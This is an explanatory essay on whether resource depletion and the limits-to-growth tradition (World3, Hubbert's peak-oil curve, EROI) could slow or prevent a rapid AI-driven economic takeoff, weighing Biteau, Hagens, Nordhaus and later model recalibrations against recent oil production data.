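# Resource depletion and the limits to growth as arguments against a rapid AI takeoff

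## What is the argument, and what kinds of takeoff does it concern?

The limits-to-growth argument holds that an economy on a finite planet cannot expand forever, because expansion uses up the cheap fuels and rich ores it depends on. The name comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model called World3 to project population, industry, food, pollution and resources. For decades people debated the argument as it applied to ordinary growth of two or three per cent a year. More recently, some writers have used it against the prospect of an AI takeoff, in which growth would be much faster.

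A takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence makes technology or the economy grow many times faster than before. Most scenarios start from AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such systems need chips and electricity, and the robots and factories they might build need steel, copper and fuel. According to the argument, if those inputs are becoming scarcer, the takeoff will stall or never start.

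### The argument step by step

Corentin Biteau made the case at length in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Biteau (2022), in *The great energy descent (short version)*, predicts an "energy descent", a lasting fall in the energy available to the world, and puts its probability in the coming decades above 85 per cent. The conclusion about AI is more tentative: in some scenarios the descent could prevent its development. With the steps numbered, the argument that runs from depletion to AI looks like this:

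1. People extract the best deposits first, so each further barrel or tonne costs more energy and capital.
2. The cheapest supplies have already peaked, above all conventional oil (crude that flows from ordinary wells) and the richest ores.
3. Economic growth requires more extraction every year.
4. Substitutes cannot arrive soon enough, or on a large enough scale, to fill the gap.
5. Growth therefore slows or reverses, and a rapid AI takeoff fails.

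In *The great energy descent part 1* (2022), Biteau calls the first premise the "low-hanging-fruit principle". He distinguishes a peak in production from running out. Plenty of oil stays in the ground after the peak, but less comes up each year and fewer people can afford it. He also grants that better technology has so far made up for worse deposits. Costs therefore rise only where deposits worsen faster than methods improve, which does not follow merely from the easiest deposits being used first.

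The third premise drew the sharpest exchange in the comments under Biteau's short version. One commenter noted that energy use per person had risen by only about 12 per cent in four decades, while output per person had more than doubled. Biteau answered that this is relative decoupling, in which the world gets more output from each unit of energy but total energy use still climbs. He also conceded that causation between energy and growth probably runs both ways. The commenter's figures show that output and energy use don't have to rise at the same rate. But Biteau expects the energy supply to shrink, and the figures don't show whether the world economy could grow if that happened.

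Biteau's case for the fourth premise rests mostly on time and money. By his figures, nuclear plants take 10 to 15 years to build, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70. Factories that make solar panels and wind turbines still run on fossil fuels, and so do the lorries and ships that carry the parts. High prices should speed up the transition, but Biteau argues that they can only rise so far, because once energy spending reaches about a tenth of world output, a recession follows and the money for new mines and smelters runs out. Dave Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people through global disasters, discussed the posts with him and disagreed on this point. Denkenberger holds that once a substitute is on the market, somebody will scale it up because the rewards are enormous. Much of the wider disagreement about depletion depends on which of them is right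 about investment.

Biteau has partly changed his view. In a later forum exchange, he wrote that renewables had improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that he now worried less about a permanent shortage by 2050 than about disruption while the world replaces its fossil-fuelled machinery.

The last step contains two inferences, first that more expensive resources slow growth, and then that slower growth causes a takeoff to fail. The second inference needs separate support, because a technology can advance quickly in a stagnant economy.

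### Measuring depletion

A few quantities recur throughout the debate, and people often confuse them.

A mineral's resources are all the deposits, known or inferred, that might one day be worth extracting. Its reserves are the part that geologists know well enough and companies can mine profitably at today's prices. Suppose a district has copper resources of 10 million tonnes, of which 4 million are reserves. If the price rises and another 3 million tonnes become worth mining, reserves grow to 7 million even though nobody has found any new copper. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore gives a poor estimate of when a metal will run out.

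Ore grade is the share of mined rock that is the wanted metal. Ignoring losses, a tonne of copper takes 100 tonnes of ore at a grade of 1 per cent and 200 tonnes at 0.5 per cent, so halving the grade doubles the rock miners must haul and crush.

A stock limit caps how much of a material anyone can extract in total, and a flow limit caps how much they can extract in a year. A country might own enough lithium for a century and still be unable to double its output next year, because a new mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production, according to Biteau. Flow limits can delay a takeoff, but ending one permanently requires a stock limit or a flow limit that no amount of building can lift.

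Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, roughly 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. An economy that grows at 2 per cent doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows at 10 per cent in about 7. Much of the depletion argument's force comes from the fact that, under steady exponential growth, people use as much in each doubling time as in all the time before. If yearly use is *e*^(*gt*), where *g* is the growth rate and *t* is time from today, then total use up to now is 1/*g*. Use over the next doubling time is (2 − 1)/*g*, which is the same. According to Biteau, at the current growth rate the world would use as much energy in the next 30 years as in the last 10,000.

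If a material's remaining stock is ten times everything ever extracted, and use doubles every 30 years, the stock will last about a century. If use began to double every year instead, the stock would last a little over eight years. A very fast takeoff would therefore reach stock limits sooner. But yearly use would by then have grown about 300-fold, and few people would say that depletion had prevented a takeoff.

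### Software and industry

"Takeoff" covers at least two processes that make very different demands on mines and oil wells.

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. If the AI systems doing this research find a way to run on half the computation, the existing chips can run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. The loop doesn't require more mining, only electricity for existing machines, spare parts, and funding. How far it could go without more chips is disputed, but that dispute doesn't involve ore grades.

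An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. If a robot-run plant can produce a copy of itself in a year, one plant becomes eight after three years and about a thousand after ten. Each copy needs its own steel, copper, concrete and power supply. The limits-to-growth tradition has always dealt with this kind of growth, but at a far slower pace.

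Writers who argue that resource depletion will impede a rapid AI takeoff differ on when it will do so. Some expect it to happen before AI matures, some while companies are building AI, and some only after AI has automated labour. They seldom say which stage they mean, and the three claims depend on different premises.

### Depletion shrinks the economy before AI matures

AI's own energy use plays almost no part in Biteau's argument. In the comments under the short version, he wrote that AI uses little energy but that a breakdown in the capacity to invest might stop it. In his account, expensive energy leads to recession and financial crisis, companies in trouble cut spending that will not pay off soon, and the long supply chains behind microchips begin to fail.

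Nate Hagens, who has long written and broadcast about energy and depletion, held a similar view. Introducing a 2024 episode of his podcast, The Great Simplification, he said he expected "energy and other limits" to arrive before the AI future that his guest, Daniel Schmachtenberger, was about to describe, though he deferred to Schmachtenberger on the subject.

All four premises have to hold here. If growth can continue on less extraction, or if substitutes arrive in time, the economy does not shrink. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the decline will come before the AI does. Biteau's series concedes that an AGI due within about ten years of 2022 would be largely out of reach of the energy descent, and AI has advanced quickly. By mid-2026, Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* reported that the AI model Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic,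 its developer. An energy decline that began in the late 2030s would confirm much of what Biteau says about energy but might still come too late to matter for AI.

A 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, asked how likely it is that energy decline will seriously delay or end future AI development, and described three camps. The first expects civilisation to fall back to a pre-industrial standard of living once oil with a high energy return on investment (the energy delivered divided by the energy spent to obtain it) has gone. The second sees no cause for worry, since predictions of peak oil have failed before. The third expects some simplification while countries build up renewables and nuclear power. The poster did not rule out the first view, but neither the poster nor anyone who replied estimated its probability. The most useful reply noted that oil is mainly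 a transport fuel and rarely used to generate electricity, so coal and gas matter more for powering data centres. An oil shortage would not cut off power to servers in most places, but it could still affect AI development through mining, shipping or a general economic slump.

### Energy and materials cap the building of AI

By 2026 Hagens was instead locating the obstacle in the physical needs of data centres. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) replies to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens objects that the essay contains almost nothing about energy, water or materials. A data centre is a physical machine made of silicon, copper, concrete and cooling equipment, and it depends on long and politically fragile supply chains. He cites silver, which had just passed $115 an ounce and by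 his account then made up 40 per cent of the cost of a solar panel. He expects constraints to come from permits, grid capacity, fuel costs and local water supplies.

This version depends on a narrow form of the original argument's fourth premise, that companies cannot get enough power, chips and metal in the few years that matter. It does not require the world economy to shrink or growth in general to depend on extraction, and it makes little difference whether conventional oil has peaked. The narrower premise concerns how quickly supplies can be delivered. Several of the obstacles Hagens lists, such as permits and grid connections, are not forms of depletion and would delay data centres even if ores were plentiful.

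Prices are another problem for the argument. Hagens himself observes that AI is already outbidding other users for energy, land and industrial capacity. As long as it can do so, scarcity will affect everyone else first. This gives reason to doubt a hope that Rollo reports from Michael Harvey's book *The Age of Humachines*, that resource limits will stop technology companies before they finish merging people with machines. A reader who commented on Rollo's article had once shared this hope but gave it up, because they thought events were moving too fast and technology companies would get whatever energy was left before anyone else.

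A critic writing on the EA Forum in 2026 made a related complaint, that AI safety research ignores physical limits altogether. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a 2025 statement of the field's agenda, leaves out resource constraints and material supply chains, and nobody has worked out how much material the AI build-out and the energy transition would together need from the same mines. The critic fears that AI will go ahead in a world of failing institutions and broken supply chains, where safety measures designed for stable conditions no longer work. The critic does not forecast that AI will stop, so someone could accept all of this and still expect a rapid takeoff.

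### Depletion stops physical expansion after AI has automated labour

In his essay, Amodei anticipates economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. Hagens asks whether this is physically possible, and whether a country of geniuses might push humanity towards its limits faster. He says the economy would double every five to ten years at those rates, but the formula above gives about three and a half to seven years, which if anything strengthens his case. He poses this only as a question and does not calculate where the limit lies.

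Anyone who takes this position grants that AI arrives and can do the work. The third premise is then easy to defend, because an industrial explosion means making more physical things, which requires more material or at least much more recycling. The second premise is no longer needed, since whether the cheapest oil peaked in 2008 matters much less than how steeply costs rise from here. The argument now rests mainly on the fourth premise, which has to be far stronger than anything Biteau defended. He expected substitution to be slow because of tight investment and long construction times in an economy run by people. Anyone making the argument here has to show that substitutes would come too late even if machines did the research and building. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, rejects that claim, arguing that natural-resource limits alone would not prevent such an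 explosion and that oil is the only resource that would run short.

Hagens has also suggested that AI could affect depletion. *Peak Oil, AI, and the Straw*, a March 2024 episode of The Great Simplification, raises the possibility that AI will find ways to recover more oil from existing fields while increasing world energy demand. In his 2026 reply to Amodei, Hagens adds a political mechanism that he labels partly speculative. He suggests that governments with debts they cannot repay, and with growth that resource limits may already be slowing, have come to see AI as the last thing that might let them escape the problem. If he is right, scarcity gives them a reason to build AI sooner.

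## What did The Limits to Growth model, and has the world followed it?

Anyone who argues that depletion will shrink the economy before AI matures has to explain how poorer deposits lead to falling output, and roughly when the fall will come. The best-known attempt to explain both is still World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. According to Hayes (2012), *Computation and the Human Predicament*, World3 grew out of a model that Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sketched on a flight home from a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome. The club, an informal network seeking new approaches to social and environmental problems, then commissioned a larger version from a team led by Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*,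 which sold about 10 million copies.

### How World3 works

World3 has five parts: population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each part tracks one or more stocks, such as the number of people or the value of the world's factories. The program moves from 1900 to 2100 in small steps, and at each step it adds what flows into a stock and subtracts what flows out. Population grows through births and shrinks through deaths, while industrial capital grows through investment and shrinks through wear and tear. The resource stock has no inflow, so it can only fall.

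Two feedback loops make the system grow. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which goes into building more factories. The second loop would also drive an industrial explosion.

Other loops work against growth. If food per person falls, more people die, although industry can respond by moving capital into farming. Factories and farms pollute, and heavy pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Many of these effects are delayed. Some pollutants take 20 years to make anyone ill, and a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after families have shrunk to replacement size. A fast-growing system can therefore pass a limit well before anything slows it down, and then fall back, a pattern *The Limits to Growth* calls overshoot and collapse.

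Every quantity in World3 is a world total or a world average. The model combines coal, oil, iron and copper into a single generic resource, measured in abstract units. It is still complicated. Hayes translated the program line by line into another programming language and found about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, most of which the modellers had to estimate.

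### How depletion acts in the model

Depletion slows growth in World3 through the amount of capital that extraction needs. Capital that works on finding and extracting resources cannot make goods. Wikipedia's *World3* gives the relation as:

industrial output = capital × other factors × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of industrial capital that goes to obtaining resources. If *s* rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the last term falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and the same factories yield about 53 per cent of what they did before.

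The shape of the curve for *s* matters a great deal. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) explains that the modellers held the share at 5 per cent until people had used nearly half the resource, to allow for better methods of discovery and extraction. After that it climbs steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the resource is left. The modellers based the curve on evidence such as the cost of oil exploration in the United States. World3 therefore includes Biteau's low-hanging-fruit principle, but it also assumes that technology keeps pace with worsening deposits for roughly the first half of the stock and then falls behind.

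Falling output leads to collapse only when investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out. For example, an industry might have 300 units of capital, which could make 100 units of goods a year if none were needed for extraction. Each year it reinvests 30 per cent of its output, and 20 units of capital wear out. With 5 per cent of capital in extraction, output is 95 and investment 28.5, so capital grows by 8.5 units. With 50 per cent in extraction, output is 50 and investment 15, so capital shrinks by 5 units. Growth turns into decline when extraction takes a third of all capital, because investment then equals the 20 units that wear out. On World3's curve, extraction reaches that share while more than a third of the resource is still in the ground.

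### The runs

The 1972 book describes a dozen runs of the model, each with different assumptions. Four of them matter most for the later debate.

| Run | What the modellers assumed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Behaviour and policy stay as they were from 1900 to 1970; resources would last 250 years at 1970 rates of use | Extraction absorbs the capital that industry needs, and output and population collapse in the 21st century |
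| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock, everything else unchanged | Industry grows larger, and pollution causes the collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources, recycling that cuts the need for new material by three-quarters, pollution per unit of output cut by the same fraction, doubled crop yields, perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution end growth together before 2100 |
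| Stabilised world | Advanced technology plus two-child families, longer-lived capital and a shift from goods to services | Population and output level off without a collapse |

Doubling the resources makes so little difference because use grows exponentially. If use keeps growing by 4 per cent a year, a stock that would last 250 years at today's rate is gone in about 60 years, and one twice as large is gone in about 76.

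The collapse can happen even without population growth. *The Limits to Growth* includes a run in which population stays constant after 1975 and everything else follows the standard run. Industrial capital still grows until resources run short and the industrial system collapses. This is relevant to an economy run by robots, where output could grow quickly without more people.

The world economy is still growing in 2000 in every one of the book's model runs, as Turner points out, although many people believe the book predicted a collapse by then. Turner traces how the error spread. A 1972 review in the *New York Times* said the authors had stated that reserves of vital materials would be exhausted within 40 years, but the figures came from the US Bureau of Mines. Later critics quoted the lifetimes of known reserves from a table in the book and ignored the neighbouring column, which allowed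 for reserves to expand. By 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim about 2000.

*The Limits to Growth* stressed that none of its graphs was a prediction and that even the timing of the standard run had no exact meaning. But it also said that, without major change, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a loose forecast, and its deadline is still more than four decades away.

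### Comparing the runs with data

Turner, then at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with three of the runs: standard, comprehensive technology and stabilised world. The modellers had tuned World3 to data from before 1970, so the comparison used data that had played no part in the tuning. For each variable, Turner calculated the typical gap between run and data as a percentage of the data's average. In the standard run, the gap was below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate. Industrial output per person was within 15 per cent of the observed figure for 2000, and food per person was within about 5 per cent. The other two runs showed far more food, goods and services than the world had, and less than half the pollution.

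This was a respectable result for a model from 1972, but it shows less about depletion than people often suppose. The two rival runs assume sweeping changes from the mid-1970s that no government carried out, so they were likely to fit poorly however depleted the world's mines were. Turner accepts that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. He counted only energy as a resource and treated metals and other minerals as effectively unlimited. Between 76 and 91 per cent of the original energy stock remained in 2000, depending on how much coal and unconventional fuel one includes. That range was too wide to tell the three runs apart.

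Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) repeated the comparison using data available in 2019, a later version of World3 and a fourth run, with doubled resources. The article grew out of a Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, published under the name Branderhorst (2020). The thesis's hypothesis was that the standard run would fit best, as it had for Turner, but the doubled-resources and comprehensive technology runs came closest to the data, followed by the standard run and then the stabilised world.

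Of the two best-fitting runs, the one with doubled resources ends in a steep collapse caused by pollution, while the comprehensive technology run ends in only a moderate decline. Branderhorst could not say which run the world was following, because several variables diverge noticeably only after 2020 and a few more years of data might reverse the ranking.

The result is a problem for anyone who uses World3 as evidence of depletion, because neither of these runs uses the original estimate of resources. In the later version of the model, the doubled-resources run also changes the share of capital that extraction needs. According to the software company Wolfram's documentation for its copy of World3, that share stays at 5 per cent until about four-fifths of the enlarged stock has gone. The run therefore removes most of the mechanism that causes the collapse in the standard run.

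Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model to real data. A program varied 35 of World3's parameters one at a time, kept the value that brought the model closest to eight data series, and repeated the process until the fit stopped improving. Most of the series covered about 50 years. The overall error fell by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses because resources run short, now between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks only towards the end of the century.

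The fit gives little support to that cause, though. No data series measures how much of the world's resources remain, so Nebel and colleagues used yearly changes in fossil fuel consumption, from which almost nothing can be learned about what is left. Their best estimate of the original stock also depended on where the search began. It was slightly below the standard run's stock when the search started from that figure, and about 30 per cent above it when the search started from double. The refitted model matches industrial output and pollution much better than the standard run does, but it matches food and resource use slightly worse, and its error for human welfare is twice the standard run's. One of its new values implies more workers than there are people of working age. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the date of the peak.

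Berndt Warm, a German writer with a background in physics, checked that date in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), a guest post on a blog about societal collapse. Warm reproduced the refitted model and compared its curve for industrial output with world motor vehicle production. The model predicted a slump in output by 2025, but vehicle production did not slump. Warm, who suspects that the pandemic years distorted the data behind the refit, then adjusted only the original resource stock until the model's industrial output matched vehicle production as closely as possible. This raised the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units and moved the peak to about the present.

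Changing the assumed resource stock, which nobody can measure, by less than a fifth was therefore enough to rescue the forecast. Warm admits that vehicle production could fit any of three different stocks, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028. Vehicles are also only one product, and Warm says subsidies for electric cars helped raise their numbers in 2025. A stronger test would need broader industrial data and a stock fixed in advance.

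The projected peak in industrial output has moved more than once. Warm places it in about 2010 in the 1972 standard run, about 2018 in the technical report that followed, and 2023 after the refit. Some of the delay reflects larger assumed resource stocks. Other forecasts from the model have failed more plainly. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) reported that in the baseline run of the 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, food production per person peaks in 1994 and drops by 40 per cent over the next three decades. Nothing like that happened, and even Warm, who believes that the collapse is close, found no slowdown in world production of cereals or meat up to 2023.

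### Objections to the model's structure

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked this style of modelling in 1973 as measurement without data. In a 1992 paper he made the same complaint about the sequel, whose equations were largely invented instead of estimated from economic evidence. He also objected that in the model, people cannot replace a scarce input with a plentiful one and technology does not keep improving. Other economists added that World3 has no working market, in which scarcity would raise prices and so reward anyone who found an alternative.

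To show how much this matters, Nordhaus built a much smaller model, with output given by

*Y* = *H* · *L*^0.6 · *R*^0.1 · *T*^0.1 · *K*^0.2

Here *L* is labour, *R* the flow of natural resources, *T* land, *K* capital and *H* the level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, and each year people use up a constant fraction *μ* of the remaining resources. If technology stands still, output per person falls for ever, as in the gloomier runs of World3. If technology improves at a yearly rate *h*, output per person rises as long as

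*h* > 0.2*n* + 0.1*μ*

where *n* is population growth. With population growing at 1 per cent and resource use at 0.5 per cent of the remaining stock, the threshold is 0.25 per cent a year. Rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2 per cent.

The example shows that continuing progress can reverse the model's conclusion, but not that progress will always be enough. The formula assumes that labour and capital can replace resources without limit. If every unit of output instead needs some minimum amount of material, the economy must eventually shrink along with the supply. Nordhaus concedes this, and adds that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. He considers how far substitution can go to be an empirical question.

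The Limits to Growth has answers to much of this. It deliberately leaves out a general variable for technology, because a contraceptive pill and an offshore drilling rig affect quite different parts of the world system, and it tests inventions one at a time. In the model runs, each invention removed one limit, and the economy then grew until it reached the next. But most of the improvements tested were single steps. Cutting the material needed per unit of output to a quarter lets output double twice before resource use returns to its old rate, whereas an improvement of 2 per cent every year would let output keep growing by about 2 per cent a year with no increase in resource use. Later versions of the model let technology respond to problems as they arise, and overshoot was still by far the most common outcome. The book also argues that even large changes to the model's numbers shift the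 date of a collapse but not the pattern. Nordhaus replied that such tests keep the assumptions that cause the decline, so the pattern is bound to return.

The defence of *The Limits to Growth* on prices is partly right. In the book's account of the standard run, resource prices rise as mines run down, and the model represents that cost as a growing share of capital going to extraction. But the model leaves out that high prices also make people look for cheaper alternatives.

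Some defenders of the model now accept that its outcome is built in. In *50+ years of World Models*, Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who has long championed *The Limits to Growth*, grants that this accusation is "basically true". He adds that the United Nations' population projections avoid collapse only because they leave out everything that might cause one. He argues that the growth and decline of a system that feeds on a stock of resources follow from thermodynamics. That may well be true of an oilfield, but it is true of a whole economy only if the economy has no other source of energy, and sunlight does not run down as people use it.

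World3 does not include renewable energy, which Warm lists among its main gaps. Warm also notes that Randers, one of the four original authors, predicted in a 2012 book that fossil fuel use would peak around 2030 because of the switch to renewables rather than shortage. Randers expected industrial production to peak around 2045 and then decline more gently than in World3. Turner treats fully replacing fossil fuels with solar power as roughly equivalent to having unlimited resources, and observes that model runs with unlimited resources still hit other limits. This preserves the model's general warning but not the depletion argument, because the obstacle in those runs is pollution or food.

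*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy*, a 2026 preprint, argues that the design of the simulated scenarios allows the world to avoid collapse only through coordinated global limits on population, capital and pollution.

World3 has no technology variable, which matters more for AI than it did for the debates of 1972. If AI made invention much faster, the model would reflect this only if somebody changed its settings by hand. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) does add computing to the model, as data centres that contribute to pollution.

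### Can a good fit reveal a turning point?

Turner argues that the model's match with data from 1970 to 2000 provides "a degree of validation", because all five parts of World3 affect one another and a serious flaw in one should soon spoil the results in the others. But his own data contain a counterexample: the standard run's birth and death rates were both wrong, yet it matched world population closely because the two errors cancelled out.

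The standard run's fit with the data up to 2000 does not test its forecast of a collapse caused by resource depletion. In World3, extraction takes a constant 5 per cent of capital until about half the resource has gone, and Turner estimates that at least three-quarters of it remained in 2000. The part of the model that causes the collapse had therefore not yet begun to operate. Without it, the standard run would have looked practically the same up to that year and fitted the data just as well.

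The data do support the model's account of growth, including how births, investment and output build on one another. Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) tuned World3 to figures for 1995 to 2012 but did not assess overshoot, saying that accurate data on the physical limits do not exist. Nebel and colleagues date the collapse, but they consider their refitted model valid only while its curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies once a decline set in. The Limits to Growth (1972) applied the same restriction to its own graphs.

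Evidence about the turning point has to come from the mechanism itself, above all from whether each unit of a resource is taking more labour and capital to extract. Nordhaus's paper gives some early figures for the United States, where output per hour of work between 1973 and 1989 rose by 6 per cent a year in copper mining and 3.4 per cent in coal mining, but fell by 3.5 per cent a year in oil and gas. At least in that country and period, technology more than offset depletion in copper and coal mining, but not in oil and gas. World3 would average all of these into a single resource.

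## Has cheap oil peaked, and could that end growth?

Oil and gas were the exception in Nordhaus's American figures. Writers on depletion worry about oil more than any other fuel, because nearly all lorries, ships and aircraft run on it. The argument's second premise, that the cheapest supplies have peaked, should hold for oil if it holds for any resource.

### Hubbert's curve

The usual way to predict a peak comes from M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), Hubbert reasoned that output of a finite resource starts at zero, rises, and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve is all the oil anyone will ever extract. Given an estimate of that total and the amount already extracted, a forecaster has little freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.

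Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand. He later used a symmetrical bell-shaped curve, which has the equation

*P* = *kQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*)

where *P* is yearly output, *Q* is everything extracted so far, *U* is the total that people will ever recover, and *k* is the growth rate at the start. While *Q* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at nearly the rate *k*. As *Q* approaches *U*, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Output peaks when half the oil has gone, at *kU*/4 a year, and then falls as fast as it rose. The equation also offers a way to estimate *U*. Dividing both sides by *Q* gives a straight line, so an analyst can plot *P*/*Q* against *Q* for past years and extend the line until it reaches zero.

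Hubbert considered totals of 150 and 200 billion barrels for the United States. Production would peak in about 1965 with the lower total and in about 1970 with the higher one, so a third more oil would delay the peak by only five years. American output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and stayed fairly close to the curve for the higher total into the 1990s. By 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day.

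Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense shale so that the oil inside can flow. American output climbed to 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, the most any country has ever produced, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). That is about 40 per cent above the 1970 peak, whereas Hubbert's curve shows output dwindling away by 2025.

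Hubbert's estimate of *U* was too low because it included only the oil people could recover with the methods and prices he could foresee. The United States has since extracted well over 200 billion barrels. His forecast for the world went wrong in the same way. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted a peak of 12.5 billion barrels a year in about 2000. Output that year was about twice as high and still rising.

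Hubbert's method works only once somebody knows which kinds of oil to count. It accurately described conventional American oil production for decades but did not predict the rise of shale. Hubbert's defenders can reply that shale output will follow a bell curve of its own, and it probably will. Shale wells run down within a few years, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that American output is levelling off as shale fields deplete faster.

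### The peak in conventional crude

The claim that conventional oil has peaked has respectable support. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich oil-importing countries, projected in *World Energy Outlook 2010* that conventional crude output would never return to its 2006 peak of 70 million barrels a day. The 2018 edition moved the peak to 2008, at 69.5 million, and reported a fall of about 2.5 million since then. Output was almost flat from 2005 to 2008, so a small data revision can change the peak year.

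Geology was probably not the only cause. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) hold back output to support prices, and shale drew away investment that might have gone into conventional fields. Still, Biteau was right that conventional crude output stopped growing about 20 years ago, and it did so while prices were high enough to encourage drilling almost anywhere.

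Total world production of crude oil and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, was about 74 million barrels a day in 2008. It had grown to 86.7 million by February 2026, according to EIA data in *Record High February World Oil Production* (Ovi, 2026), a post on the oil depletion blog Peak Oil Barrel. American shale accounts for most of the increase, and Canada's oil sands for much of the rest.

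Headlines often give a larger figure, now above 100 million barrels a day, which also counts biofuels and the liquids that companies separate from natural gas. A barrel of those gas liquids holds about two-thirds as much energy as a barrel of crude, so the larger figure overstates the energy supply. The record for crude and condensate excludes both biofuels and gas liquids.

### How much energy is left over

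A barrel of shale oil or oil-sands crude usually takes more energy to produce than a barrel from an old Saudi field. If the extra energy is large, the world could pump more oil each year and have less to use. Energy return on investment (EROI) measures this. At an EROI of 10, a tenth of a field's gross output pays for its own production. The share left over is

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

The term 1/EROI does for energy what *s*, the share of capital that goes to extraction, does in World3.

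| EROI | Share of gross energy left over | Gross energy needed to deliver one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 |

When EROI halves from 20 to 10, the share of energy left after extraction falls only from 95 to 90 per cent, and producers can make up the loss by extracting about 6 per cent more. When EROI falls from 5 to 2, that share drops from 80 to 50 per cent, and producers have to extract 60 per cent more to deliver the same amount. Writers on the subject call this steep drop at low EROI the "net energy cliff". EROI could decline for decades before a society noticed much effect, so it matters a great deal how close oil and gas are to the cliff.

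Gagnon, Hall and Brinker (2009), in *A Preliminary Investigation of Energy Return on Energy Investment for Global Oil and Gas Production*, estimated the ratio from the accounts of publicly traded companies, converting their spending into energy. Their estimates were 26 for 1992, 35 for 1999 and 18 for 2006. Although the ratio nearly halved between 1999 and 2006, the share of energy left after subtracting what production used fell only from 97 to 94 per cent.

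American figures go back further. *A New Long Term Assessment of Energy Return on Investment* (Guilford, Hall and colleagues, 2011) found a ratio of about 20 from 1919 to 1972. It fell to about 8 in 1982, recovered to about 17 for most of the next two decades, and dropped to about 11 by the late 2000s. The 1982 low came at the height of a drilling boom. When prices soar, companies drill poorer prospects, and the ratio falls for a while even though the geology has hardly changed. A few low years are therefore weak evidence of depletion.

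Where researchers draw the boundary affects the ratio more than any of these swings do. All the figures above are measured at the well, but refining crude and delivering it to customers also take energy. Brockway, Owen and colleagues (2019) put the ratio for fossil fuels as a whole above 25 at the point of extraction, but at only about 6 for the finished fuels that people buy and about 3 for electricity from fossil fuels. Some researchers would also count the energy behind workers' wages or the roads that tankers use. Widening the boundary lowers the ratio, so oil measured at the well can't be meaningfully compared with solar power measured at the socket.

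Most of the energy used between the well and the filling station goes into refining and transport, which need not take more energy as oilfields deplete. Depletion therefore need not push a ratio of 6 over the cliff, even though it seems uncomfortably close. At that ratio, about 17 per cent of the energy is used to produce and deliver the rest. As a rough illustration, suppose extraction accounts for 4 of those 17 points. If extraction took twice as much energy, the net share would fall from 83 to 79 per cent, which is a real loss but nowhere near a collapse.

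*Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy, Longaretti and colleagues, 2021) is much more pessimistic. It estimates that producing oil liquids already took 15.5 per cent of the energy in them, an EROI of about 6.5, and projects that this share will reach half by 2050. Gross output would then have to grow by about 1.8 per cent a year to keep net output constant. The projection combines a forecast of oil production with an assumed decline in EROI, so it shows how serious such a decline would be but is not independent evidence that it will happen.

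The energy used to produce oil also need not come from oil. Producers in Canada burn natural gas to make the steam that loosens oil sands, in effect turning a fuel that is hard to use in a lorry into one that is easy to use. This can be profitable even at a low energy return on investment (EROI), as long as gas is plentiful. How serious a low EROI for oil is therefore depends on what else the energy system as a whole can run on.

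### Testing the forecasts of 2022

Biteau made two forecasts about oil production that people can now check, at least partly. *The great energy descent (short version)* says that production might never return to its November 2018 level, the record at the time, and that it would decline before 2040.

World oil output passed its November 2018 level before the war with Iran began. Peak Oil Barrel's *October World Oil Production Drops* (2026) reported that output of crude and condensate reached 86.4 million barrels a day in September 2025, and suggested that this might remain the world peak for several years. Output passed that peak five months later, in February 2026, when it was more than 2 million barrels a day above the November 2018 level.

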